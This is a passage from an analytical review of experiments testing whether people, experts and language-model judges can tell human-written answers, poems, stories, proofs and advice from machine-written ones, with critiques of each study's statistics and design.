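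Friends can also check some personal answers more easily than others. A friend probably knows whether you climb but may not know where you expect to be working in ten years, and you may not know either. Accuracy was highest on interests, at 57.7%, and lowest on future predictions, at 50.6%, which fits this explanation. But chance could easily produce a 7-point difference between two types.

ECHO's judges also could not ask for something only the real person would know. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test in which a judge chatted with two hidden parties, one of whom was pretending to be a particular person the judge knew. Asking "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have exposed the impostor at once. The researchers therefore assigned topics that gave nobody an advantage, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper,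 and disqualified participants who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic.

With those rules, 20 friends and colleagues of one researcher tried to tell the researcher from a system built on ten years of the researcher's messages. They succeeded in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. That is close to the 61% that ECHO's acquaintances scored on general questions, which are more like the elephant question than questions about someone's feelings are. However, the 95% interval for 13 out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

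Wellyanto and colleagues also ran ten other rounds in which the system competed against one of the researcher's friends, both pretending to be the researcher. The judges chose the system seven times. Ten rounds are too few to show that the machine was the better impostor, but ECHO has no such comparison, and a deception rate of 43% is easier to interpret if we know how often a friend doing an impression would succeed. Perhaps a friend would do no better than GPT-4-Turbo on questions about someone's hopes for the future.

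Ng and colleagues offer a different explanation of the gap, based on the general questions. They suggest that abstract questions and problems needing a definite solution expose a lack of creative or interdisciplinary thinking in the models. The experiment provides little evidence for this. The judges had to identify their friend's answer, not the better one, so they could recognize a model's answer to a philosophical question because it was more thoughtful than the friend's, or because it was a tidy essay where the friend wrote two sentences. The researchers also didn't rate the answers for creativity.

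### The machine judges

Ng and colleagues also gave the acquaintances' task to three language models, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each model read the person's profile and then ten pairs of answers at a time. The 700 pairs covered all ten participants, seven systems and ten questions per person. The models judged every pair three times, but at a setting that makes their output nearly the same each time, so the repeats add little information.

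The researchers ran the test twice. In one version the model had to pick the human's answer and in the other the machine's.

| Judge | Accuracy when asked for the human answer | Accuracy when asked for the machine answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | 50.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 37.1% | 62.9% |

Gemini was near chance on both versions. Its second figure is the average over the seven systems. (The paper's overall error rate for it, 41.0%, must be a mistake, as the lowest of the seven rates is 42.3%.)

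GPT-4 usually picked the machine's answer, whichever one the researchers asked for. When asked for the human answer, it chose the machine's 91.4% of the time. When asked for the machine answer, it was wrong only 27.9% of the time. Ng and colleagues suggest that GPT models prefer text from similar models, and that "machine-generated" is a clearer idea to them than "human-generated". The first suggestion fits GPT-4 quite well, because a model that tends to choose the answer it would have written itself will do well when asked for the machine answer and badly when asked for the human one.

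GPT-4-Turbo's choices changed with the instruction, but its accuracy was below 50% both times. It chose the machine's answer in 96.5% of pairs when asked for the human's and in 43.5% when asked for the machine's. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found a similar tendency to take the machine for the human in judges who read transcripts of live tests.

Length might explain the models' choices, because language models often favour the longer of two answers. Ng and colleagues tested for this with a control that always picks the longer answer. If a model were choosing by length, its results should rise and fall with the control's.

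GPT-4 mistook the answers of Juliet on GPT-4-Turbo for the human ones 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo did so 98.0% of the time, even though Juliet's answers were nearly always the shorter ones. Something other than length must have caused these mistakes. Length did seem to be the reason GPT-4 made the same mistake in the stories experiment by Zhao and colleagues, so the mistake probably has more than one cause.

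GPT-4-Turbo was wrong so consistently that reversing all its verdicts would give an accuracy of 96.5%. The human and machine answers therefore differed in ways that a language model could detect in nearly every pair. The acquaintances, with an accuracy of 57.2%, missed most of these differences.

Ng and colleagues don't break down the machine judges' results by question type, but the total limits how much they can have varied. GPT-4-Turbo picked the human answer in about 3.5% of the 700 pairs, or roughly 25. Half of the 700 pairs involved specific questions. Even if all 25 were among those 350, GPT-4-Turbo would have picked the machine's answer in at least about 93% of them, while the acquaintances were nearly guessing on specific questions. So the personal answers were distinguishable, but the people who knew the participants either didn't notice the clues or didn't know what they meant.

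## Factual, logical and professional questions

Factual, logical and professional questions usually have answers that a judge can check, unlike most of ECHO's questions. The judge can therefore consider mistakes, or a suspicious lack of them, as well as style.

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Guo and colleagues published an early experiment on such questions. They recruited 17 volunteers to judge samples from their collection of answers, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3). Eight volunteers used ChatGPT often and judged both pairs of answers and single answers. The other nine had never heard of ChatGPT and judged only single answers.

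The frequent users picked out ChatGPT's answer in 90% of the English pairs. When shown single answers, they recognised 81% of ChatGPT's, and the newcomers recognised 48%. These last two figures are hit rates, so they don't count human answers mistaken for ChatGPT's.

| Source of the questions | Frequent users, pairs | Frequent users, single | Newcomers, single | Average words, human / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
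| **English, all** | 90% | 81% | 48% | 143 / 198 |
| Reddit explanations | 97% | 94% | 57% | 134 / 195 |
| Open factual questions | 98% | 78% | 34% | 35 / 132 |
| Wikipedia, computing | 97% | 61% | 39% | 229 / 208 |
| Medicine | 97% | 97% | 50% | 93 / 210 |
| Finance | 79% | 73% | 58% | 202 / 226 |
| **Chinese, all** | 93% | 86% | 54% | 102 / 115 |
| Open questions | 100% | 92% | 47% | 94 / 151 |
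| Baidu Baike encyclopedia | 76% | 64% | 60% | 112 / 77 |
| Document-based questions | 100% | 90% | 13% | 24 / 78 |
| Medicine | 93% | 93% | 57% | 92 / 165 |
| Finance | 86% | 84% | 84% | 81 / 121 |
| Psychology | 100% | 100% | 60% | 255 / 165 |
| Law | 100% | 77% | 56% | 29 / 144 |

The overall accuracy of 90% for English pairs may be an error. The five sources average 94%, and the other overall accuracies in the table are within a point of their column averages.

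Results differ a lot between sources, but each had about 30 questions and a handful of testers, so the low score for English finance pairs may reflect who judged them as much as the questions. The newcomers' 13% on Chinese document-based questions is far below chance. They may have mistaken tidy, complete answers for a person's or labelled nearly everything human, and the hit rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

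### Does answer length explain the spread?

Length is an obvious explanation for why accuracy varied with the question. Frequent users were right on 98% of the open English pairs, where ChatGPT's 2023 answers were nearly four times as long as people's. On finance questions the lengths were much closer, and accuracy was 79%.

The rest of the table supports this only in part. In five of the twelve sets, ChatGPT's answers were on average at least 75% longer than people's, and frequent users were right on 93% to 100% of the pairs in each. In the other seven sets, the lengths were closer and accuracy ranged from 76% to 100%. So a big difference in length probably makes pairs easy to judge, but judges can do very well without one.

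Length makes very little difference to accuracy when people see one answer at a time. Frequent users recognised 77% to 97% of ChatGPT's answers in the five sets with a big difference in length and 61% to 100% in the others. Someone who sees only ChatGPT's 144-word legal answer can't compare it with the person's 29-word answer.

The encyclopedia entries are the clearest counterexample. Wikipedia's text was slightly longer than ChatGPT's, yet frequent users told the two apart in 97% of pairs. They recognised ChatGPT's entry only 61% of the time when they saw it on its own. The Chinese encyclopedia also had the lowest single-answer score in the Chinese half of the table, at 64%.

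A likely reason is that encyclopedias already sound like ChatGPT. The testers noted that ChatGPT tended to define the central concept, work through the details in order and finish with a summary, in a formal and neutral tone. People on Reddit used slang and made jokes, and frequent users identified 94% of ChatGPT's replies to the Reddit questions. If this is right, the subject matters mostly because it determines who wrote the human answers. HC3 can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the writers, because each source has its own subject and its own writers.

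### Medical and legal advice

Nov and colleagues, in a survey also from January 2023, matched the replies for length, so length was not a clue. Their judges recognised 65.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 65.1% of the clinician's, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 and almost no response bias. The lack of bias is unsurprising because the judges knew how many replies of each kind to expect.

In HC3, frequent ChatGPT users recognised 97% of ChatGPT's medical answers, and newcomers recognised 50%. All three groups read medical answers from the same early ChatGPT, so the differences in accuracy must come from the judges, the length of the answers and the human replies used for comparison.

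Accuracy on Nov and colleagues' ten questions varied by 37 points. That range is larger than the difference between their average and HC3's, and almost three times the gap between ECHO's easiest and hardest question types. Chance can't explain it, because hundreds of people judged each question and the standard error of each accuracy figure is only about 2.5 points.

This variation makes it hard to compare kinds of question using only a few of each. Suppose two kinds are equally hard on average, and questions within each kind vary as much as these did, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. An experiment with ten questions of each kind would still typically show a difference of four or five points, and would show more than ten about once in twenty attempts. With three questions of each kind, the differences would be nearly twice as large.

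People also did only a little better than chance on legal advice. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (*Objection Overruled!*, 2024) wrote 18 questions modelled on posts in a Reddit forum for British legal advice, covering traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o and three lawyers, one for each field, answered them. The researchers asked 110 UK residents to rate 18 of the answers on a six-point scale from "Definitely LLM generated" to "Definitely lawyer generated".

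Schneiders and colleagues calculated an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.59 from the ratings. The AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than a randomly chosen machine text, with ties counting as half, so 0.59 is comparable to 59% accuracy in paired trials. This is clearly above chance but far below the scores of HC3's frequent users on Chinese legal questions.

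The researchers had asked for short summaries, and the lawyers' averaged 170 words to GPT-4o's 124. In HC3, by contrast, ChatGPT's legal answers were five times as long as people's. A judge who had learned from HC3 to suspect the longer legal answer would probably have done worse than chance here.

### Academic and professional texts

Much of the recent work on professional writing uses specialists as judges. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, the review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, includes one in which Fiedler and Döpke gave 63 university lecturers excerpts in the style of German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, which is an accuracy of about 60% and a d′ of about 0.5, with a slight lean towards answering "human".

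Other specialists in the review did worse. Sixty trainee teachers were right 49.9% of the time on essays written to resemble those of 17-year-olds, and 20 surgeons were right 54% of the time on full-length manuscripts in their own field. A group of 128 medical students and doctors could not tell GPT-4o's multiple-choice exam questions from human ones. Five readers of MRI reports on the lower spine did better and were right 78% of the time.

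In his review, Ramos found that only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were reliably above 50%, and neither came from technical or professional writing. But he calculated the confidence intervals as if each person had made only one judgement. This gives an interval of 48% to 72% for the 60% accuracy of 63 lecturers, and 36% to 96% for the 78% accuracy of five readers of MRI reports. Treating every judgement as independent would also have been wrong, but under his method, even an excellent score from so few readers might not be reliably above 50%. The review is better evidence that these studies are small than that the specialists were guessing.

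University teachers from all faculties also scored well above 50% in *DEDICAITE*, a preprint on telling students' texts from ChatGPT's, with 66% accuracy in one group and 63.8% in the other. Like Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers, they did better on human texts (72%) than on ChatGPT's (58%). Knowledge of the subject can't have helped much, because only 11% of them received a text on a familiar topic. Dedicated instructions may have helped teachers outside the humanities, who were right 75% of the time with them and 59% without.

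Some claims about professionals rest on very little evidence. In *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, Wachholz, Manno and colleagues (2025) interviewed six coaches from elite sport and showed them two 12-week training plans for a first half-marathon, one written by an American running coach and the other by ChatGPT 3.5. Four of the six correctly identified ChatGPT's plan, and the researchers concluded that even professional coaches often can't tell the difference.

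Four of the six coaches were right, but six people flipping coins would get four or more right about a third of the time. The 95% interval for four out of six runs from 30% to 90%, so the coaches could be very good at telling the plans apart or unable to do it. The result also concerns only one pair of plans. One coach described ChatGPT's plan as "a general average of many plans you would find on the internet", which sounds like a clue, but all six thought it suited a beginner better than the human coach's plan.

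Papers in this literature also come out long after the models they tested. Wachholz and colleagues' paper came out in 2025, but they held the interviews in the winter of 2023–24. The surgeons' 2026 result is for ChatGPT-4. None of these figures shows how well a lecturer or a doctor would do against a model from late 2026.

### Do mistakes give the machine away?

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the model's answers for accuracy. The researchers then chose 30 accurate model answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' replies, and 98 members of the public each judged ten of these texts.

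The judges correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' replies, 53% of the accurate machine answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones. If anything, mistakes made the machine answers slightly harder to identify. Each figure comes from roughly 330 judgements, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points but probably not a large one. The three groups of texts had similar reading difficulty and average lengths of 40 to 47 words.

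The judges did surprisingly badly on the doctors' replies, some of which show obvious signs of haste. One reply, about taping an athlete's fingers, misspells "circulation" and runs several sentences together, while the model's answer to the same question has no such errors.

Members of the public may not notice errors of substance. In one of Schneiders and colleagues' traffic cases, the client said his father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained the offence as obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. He also noticed that the father supposedly "rode" over a speed bump, although the mention of a windscreen suggested a car. Another lawyer might well tell from these details which reply a lawyer wrote, but to most people both would look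 like legal advice that cites a statute.

Correct answers can also reveal a machine if people get the question wrong more often. Zhao and colleagues excluded the quarter of human answers that showed a misunderstanding of the story. Had they kept these answers, a judge could have been right about 62% of the time without considering style, by treating a misunderstanding as the sign of a person and guessing when the answers were equally good.

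To use mistakes as a clue, a judge must be able to solve the problem and know whether people or models make more of them. Which side makes more has changed since early 2023, when HC3's testers listed invented facts, such as nonexistent legal provisions, among the signs of ChatGPT. A judge who still treats mistakes as a sign of a machine will get the labels backwards on any task where current models are more accurate than the people they are compared with.

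### Logic, proofs and step-by-step answers

There is little direct evidence on logical questions. ECHO's results for logical questions didn't clearly differ from those for its other types, and Golub and colleagues' game theory experiment used exam problems rather than answers to them. Judges in live tests also ask reasoning questions, but they choose the questions themselves. The most detailed evidence on how machine reasoning differs from human reasoning comes from mathematical proofs, but hardly any of it involves people guessing whether a human or a machine wrote a proof.

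In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took proofs from research papers from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave each paper, with the proof removed, to one of 15 language models and asked it to write the missing passage in the paper's style. They then trained programs to tell the two versions apart. Their main detector, which looks at an image of the page, caught 92% of the proofs by the strongest models while flagging only one in a thousand human passages. So even writing as constrained as a proof contains plenty of information about its author.

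Whether a proof was correct made little difference to detection. Huang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mark the proofs, and their detectors caught correct machine proofs almost as often as incorrect ones. The detectors never flagged a human proof for being wrong. But detection fell sharply when the researchers removed the formulas.

In the same experiment, a detector's threshold made machine-written proofs look much harder to identify than machine-written prose. At its usual threshold, which was too strict for mathematics, the commercial detector Pangram 4 caught 80% of the machine-written prose from these papers but only 36% of the proofs when given the typesetting code. When Huang and colleagues moved the threshold so that Pangram flagged one human passage in a thousand, it caught 91% of the prose and 88% of the proofs. With text extracted from a PDF, which scrambles formulas,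 a real gap remained, at 87% and 66%. A person who assumes that anything full of symbols must be human would show the same false difference between proofs and prose.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* from scratch, and compared their proofs with a classic English translation. The human proofs averaged 314 words, and the models' averaged between 375 and 702. The models tended to argue from the foundations where Euclid would cite an earlier theorem. About 40% of their citations were to basic material such as definitions and postulates, compared with 13% of Euclid's.

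Some of this may be Euclid's style rather than that of people in general. He rarely cites his definitions, and Li and colleagues told the models to list everything they used, which would encourage extra citations. Still, people do seem to skip obvious steps, and the program described in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) imitates this on purpose. If an object belongs to a set contained in a larger one, the program concludes in a single step that the object belongs to the larger set, because a person would not bother to write out the definition.

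For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), expert referees graded 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten research-level problems. They often found that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes just appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Specialists could use this to recognize a machine's proof because they would know which steps were hard, but other readers would probably just see a thorough proof. The referees didn't guess who wrote the solutions, so their reports don't show how accurately specialists can identify machine proofs.

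The closest thing to a test on exam answers has the same limitation. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) describes a study in which graders were meant to mark GPT's solutions without recognising them. Light edits removed restated questions, surplus headings and passages where GPT set out its thinking before the solution, and turned bullet points into paragraphs. The paper reports that these edits were enough, because students' own solutions vary so much in layout that a slightly odd one doesn't stand out. That is plausible, but testing it would require graders to label each solution "student" or "machine".

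## Philosophical, moral and creative questions

Answers to "Do we have free will?", to most moral questions and to requests for a poem can't be marked right or wrong. The judge can't catch a false fact, but the person and the model both have plenty of room to show their own style. In ECHO, acquaintances were right 61% to 63% of the time on philosophical, ethical and creative questions, and the differences were too small to separate the three categories. Studies that looked at only one of these kinds of question got much more varied results.

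### Imitating one philosopher

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether a model could pass for the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. In March 2022 they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, such as whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. For each question they collected four answers from the model, without picking out the best. Judges tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

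The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. The 98 ordinary participants answered only five questions each, and their task sounds easier: they had to pick out the answer written by a human philosopher. They averaged 1.20 correct answers out of five, or 24%. That is about two standard errors above chance, so they may have had a slight ability to recognize the human answers.

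Accuracy also depended on the question. Over all ten questions, the experts chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time and each of the four machine answers about 12% of the time on average. But on two of the questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

Choosing from five answers is harder than choosing from two, so these scores look worse than they are. If judges pick the answer that seems most like Dennett, the normal-curve model behind d′ gives the accuracy they would have had with pairs: about 77% for the experts, 75% for the blog readers and 55% for the ordinary participants. The 80% that the researchers expected of the experts would have been about 93% with pairs.

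The experiment tests how well a model can imitate one well-known philosopher, Daniel Dennett, after training on his writing. An expert could ask whether an answer fits Dennett's views and style, and could reject a good argument because Dennett wouldn't have made it. The scores therefore don't measure how good the machine's philosophy was. They also don't show how often people can tell a neighbour's thoughts on free will from a chatbot's. That could be easier, because a chatbot with no one to imitate writes in its own style, or harder, because the judge doesn't know how the neighbour writes.

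### Moral explanations

In 2000 Allen and colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a person's. Because a machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a form of both tests with 286 American adults, using texts that explained why an act is or isn't wrong. Five of the ten acts harmed someone (for example, robbing a passer-by at gunpoint), and five only broke a convention (for example, wearing a T-shirt to a funeral). The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, and two raters picked the best one for each act.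 The machine answers were GPT-4's first attempts, limited to 600 characters. The researchers corrected the grammar on both sides and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion". GPT-4's answers were still about a quarter longer on average.

The judges first compared the two answers in each pair without being told that a machine had written some of them, and only seven guessed it. The researchers then told them this, showed them the same ten pairs again and asked which answer came from the computer. The judges were right about 71% of the time, although the researchers had predicted that they would do no better than chance.

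On the robbery, the student objected that the man "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 called the threat "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". For this pair, 79% of the judges identified GPT-4's answer. Accuracy on the ten pairs ranged from 58%, for setting a fire, to 82%, for trying on a shirt in a shop. Each figure has an interval of about ±5 points, so most of this spread is real. But accuracy overlapped almost completely between the two groups of acts, averaging about 70% for the harmful acts and 73% for the breaches of convention.

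Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two older models from the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Some scenarios were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Another 230 people then read about 46 answers each, one at a time, and labelled each as human or AI.

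These judges earned five cents per correct label and $1.46 on average, so they got about 29 of 46 right, or 64%. They did slightly better on the moral dilemmas than on the everyday choices, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The human and model justifications differed in length, typos and the use of "I", and the models' were more pedantic. For a third set of answers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's justifications and add typos until length and number of typos no longer distinguished them from the human ones. The journal version, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), reports accuracy consistently above chance but below 75%. It was published in August 2026, but both models date from 2022.

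### Quality as a cue

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were better. In the first round, the judges had rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students' answers, and had agreed with them more. Ratings of compassion did not differ reliably. If the suggestion is right, the quality of its answers explains both why GPT-4 passed the comparative test and why it failed the other one.

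As with mistakes, a difference in quality helps judges only if they notice it and know which author is more likely to have written the better answer. Suppose two answers address whether it's wrong to read your partner's messages. The first is a muddle about trust, and the second sets out when a worry might justify it and when it wouldn't. Two judges can agree that the second is better but disagree about which one the machine wrote. A judge who thinks of chatbots as fluent and careful will attribute the second answer to the machine, while one who thinks machines can't really reason about morality will attribute the first to it.

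The judges' preferences were too mild to fully explain their 71% accuracy. On average, the share of pairs in which they found GPT-4's answer more intelligent was about 30 percentage points larger than the share in which they found the student's more intelligent. A judge who always named the more intelligent answer as the machine's, and guessed when neither seemed more intelligent, would have been right about 65% of the time. Using the overall quality rating instead gives about 57%. Something else must have helped. About 70% of the judges mentioned word choice and about as many mentioned length, but they gave these explanations after they knew that a machine was involved, so the explanations may be partly guesses about their own reasoning.

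Another result fits poorly with the suggestion that judges identified GPT-4 mainly by the quality of its answers. They preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for the harmful acts than for the breaches of convention, but they were slightly worse at identifying GPT-4 on the harmful acts. This is weak evidence because each group had only five acts. A more direct test would be to check whether the people who most preferred GPT-4's answers were also the best at spotting them.

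In Garcia and colleagues' study, judges were less likely to agree with answers they thought a machine had written, whoever had really written them. The researchers interpret this as a bias against AI. But each judge gave both opinions about the same text, so it's also possible that judges attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them.

### Poems

Readers of poetry seem to have made that kind of inference, and it misled them. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978), excluding each poet's ten most popular poems on the site they used. They added the first five poems that ChatGPT 3.5 produced in the style of each poet. Each of 1,634 Americans read the ten poems for one poet in random order and labelled each poem as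 human or AI.

Readers judging whether a poem was written by a person or a machine were right 46.6% of the time, slightly but reliably below the 50% that guessing would give. They were more likely to call a poem human if a machine had written it than if a real poet had. The five poems they least often called human were all written by people.

In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and wit. The machine's poems scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale for overall quality, and each of its five poems scored higher than all five human ones. Telling people that a machine had written the poems lowered the ratings by 0.8 points. Porter and Machery conclude that readers find the machine's poems easier to understand and like them better, but take that enjoyment as a sign of a human author because they expect to like human poems more.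 When the researchers controlled for how much readers had liked each poem, the tendency to call the machine's poems human disappeared.

The readers' comments support this. They explained their verdicts with variations of "doesn't make sense" 144 times for human poems and 29 times for the machine's. One of the human poems, T. S. Eliot's satire of a Boston newspaper, compares the paper's readers to a field of corn. The machine's poem in the style of Sylvia Plath was plainly about sadness.

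Every line rhymed in 89% of the machine's poems but only 40% of the human ones, so a reader who labelled fully rhyming poems "AI" and all others "human" would have been right about 75% of the time. If anything, the participants took rhyme as a sign of a human author. The 75% rule wouldn't work against a model told not to rhyme, but it shows that the participants' near-chance accuracy doesn't mean the poems were alike.

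Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, has a much lower opinion of the machine's poems. He could be right even though the participants preferred them, and a reader who shared his view might do well by attributing the worse poem to the machine. Porter and Machery found that experience with poetry didn't improve accuracy, but 90% of their participants read poetry a few times a year at most, so the study had too few keen readers to show much about how well they can do.

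### Short stories

In August 2026, news outlets reported that readers can't tell AI short stories from human ones. They were covering *Bot or not*, a paper in *Judgment and Decision Making* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. It combines experiments on how people rate stories with experiments on whether they can tell if a person or an AI wrote them.

In the rating experiment, each participant read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told participants who had written their story, sometimes falsely. People found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a person had written. Weisberg's explanation for ChatGPT's higher ratings resembles Porter and Machery's. The AI stories usually stated their themes outright, while the human ones left readers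 to infer them from what the characters said and did.

In the preprint, 905 other people read human and AI stories and guessed which were which, doing no better than chance. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports this result for nearly 2,000 participants, but that figure seems to belong to the rating experiment, for which Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives 1,682. The number of stories matters more than the number of participants, and the guessing experiments may have used only the same six stories, or fewer.

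The result also limits Porter and Machery's explanation. ChatGPT's stories got higher ratings, so if readers had always taken the story they liked better for the human one, they should have scored below 50%, but they scored about 50%. Perhaps some readers mistook the stories they preferred for human ones while others recognised ChatGPT's style. People who reported more expertise with AI did better, but those who reported more expertise with fiction did not.

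Readers don't always prefer the machine's stories. Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 100 students write one entertaining story each and gave ChatGPT the same 100 instructions. Readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories than in the students'. A judge who had learned from these stories that machine stories are less absorbing would be misled by Sears and Weisberg's collection.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test in August 2025 with eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by professional authors, including Robin Hobb and Lawrence himself. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters couldn't reliably tell the difference and preferred the AI's stories. Eight stories are too few for a precise estimate, and the voters were book lovers who read his blog. Lawrence (2025) thinks that readers would clearly choose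 the human stories if they were novellas of 20,000 words. That is plausible, because a long story has to keep its plot and characters consistent, but he had no practical way to test it.

### Does an open question help the judge or the machine?

The table converts the main results to one scale, the accuracy each group would have had judging pairs of answers. The conversion assumes unbiased judges, so the last column is approximate.

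| Texts and judges | Machine writer | Reported accuracy | Chance | Equivalent in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's answers, experts | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 51% | 20% | 77% |
| Dennett's answers, blog readers | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 48% | 20% | 75% |
| Dennett's answers, ordinary participants | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 24% | 20% | 55% |
| Students' moral explanations, US adults | GPT-4 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
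| Moral and everyday justifications, online participants | GPT-3.5 models | 64% | 50% | 69% |
| Poems, US adults | ChatGPT 3.5 | 46.6% | 50% | 45% |
| Short stories, online participants | ChatGPT | no better than chance | 50% | about 50% |

The rows differ in nearly everything else as well as subject, so they don't establish that people can recognise machine philosophy and machine morality but not machine literature. The human writers were a famous philosopher, undergraduates, anonymous survey takers and celebrated poets. Two of the experiments used models told to imitate a particular writer, while Aharoni and colleagues deliberately left GPT-4 at its default settings. They also asked judges to find the computer's answer, and people did better with that instruction in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

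Differences between kinds of question are much smaller within a single experiment. Garcia and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy on moral dilemmas than on everyday choices, and Aharoni and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy on breaches of convention than on harmful acts. In Aharoni's experiment, accuracy differed by up to 24 points between individual acts. Which question is asked and who answered it seem to matter more than whether the question is moral or creative.

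The Dennett experiment gives the best evidence that open questions can help the judge. Experts did far better than ordinary participants on answers to the same questions, because an open question lets a writer show a way of thinking that some readers know. Ordinary participants got little from the same text. A personal voice is therefore most useful to judges who already know the person, or at least know how the machine writes.

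Open questions may make machine answers harder to recognize because the machine can't get a fact wrong. This probably matters little for most people. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, members of the public were no better at identifying the source of medical answers when the answers contained errors. The lack of factual errors matters more for specialists, who would have caught them.

How an open question affects accuracy also depends on how each writer answers it. When asked about a robbery, the students expressed sympathy and GPT-4 listed the rights at stake, and the judges mostly identified the writer correctly. The poets wrote difficult verse and ChatGPT wrote plain, rhyming verse, but readers drew the wrong conclusion from this large difference about who had written which.

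None of these experiments is known to have used a model from 2026. The abstract of *Bot or not* names only ChatGPT, which has run on many different models. When Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, people's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, and it might fall by a similar amount for moral explanations. But if models keep improving, their answers to moral questions will be further ahead of a typical student's. Judges who expect that could do better than Aharoni's judges, unless someone tells the model to write like a student.

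## Emotional and personal questions

Most people probably expect an answer to "How do I get over my divorce?" to show some warmth and perhaps mention the writer's own divorce, though a judge can't mark it right or wrong. If machines couldn't supply these things, emotional questions would be the easiest place to catch one. But in ECHO, acquaintances were right on only 54.6% of emotional questions and 51.0% of in-depth personal ones. Most of the other evidence comes from advice, where judges read replies by professionals and by models to the same problem.

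### Therapists and advice columnists

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a collection of posts from a site where licensed therapists answered the public. The collection dates from 2020, so the therapists can't have used ChatGPT. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions with no further instructions. The judges were 150 members of the American public and 23 licensed therapists. Each read three questions, with a therapist's answer and a model's answer to each, and rated the answers without being told that a machine had written any of them. The judges then saw the same answers again and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with the statement "This response is generated by an AI."

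Both groups were right about both answers to a question roughly 45% to 60% of the time. Someone choosing points at random would be right about both 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5), because two of the five points count as correct for each answer. Wang and colleagues use 16% as the chance level and conclude that the judges did well above it.

Comparing participants with the 16% baseline probably overstates their skill, because people don't choose points at random. Only about 10% of participants were unsure about one or both answers. A guesser who never chose "Neutral" would be right about both answers 25% of the time, or 50% if they also assumed that each pair contained one answer of each kind. Nobody told participants that, but seeing two answers to every question may have suggested it.

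A fairer comparison is between the judges who got both answers right and those who swapped them, because a guesser is equally likely to do either, whatever the guesser assumes about the pair. If 45% were right about both answers and 10% were unsure, fewer than 45% swapped them, because some judges gave both answers the same author. If 60% were right, at most 30% swapped them. So the judges could tell the answers apart to some extent, though perhaps not by much if only 45% were right. The therapists made only 69 of these double judgements and the public made 450, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for therapists.

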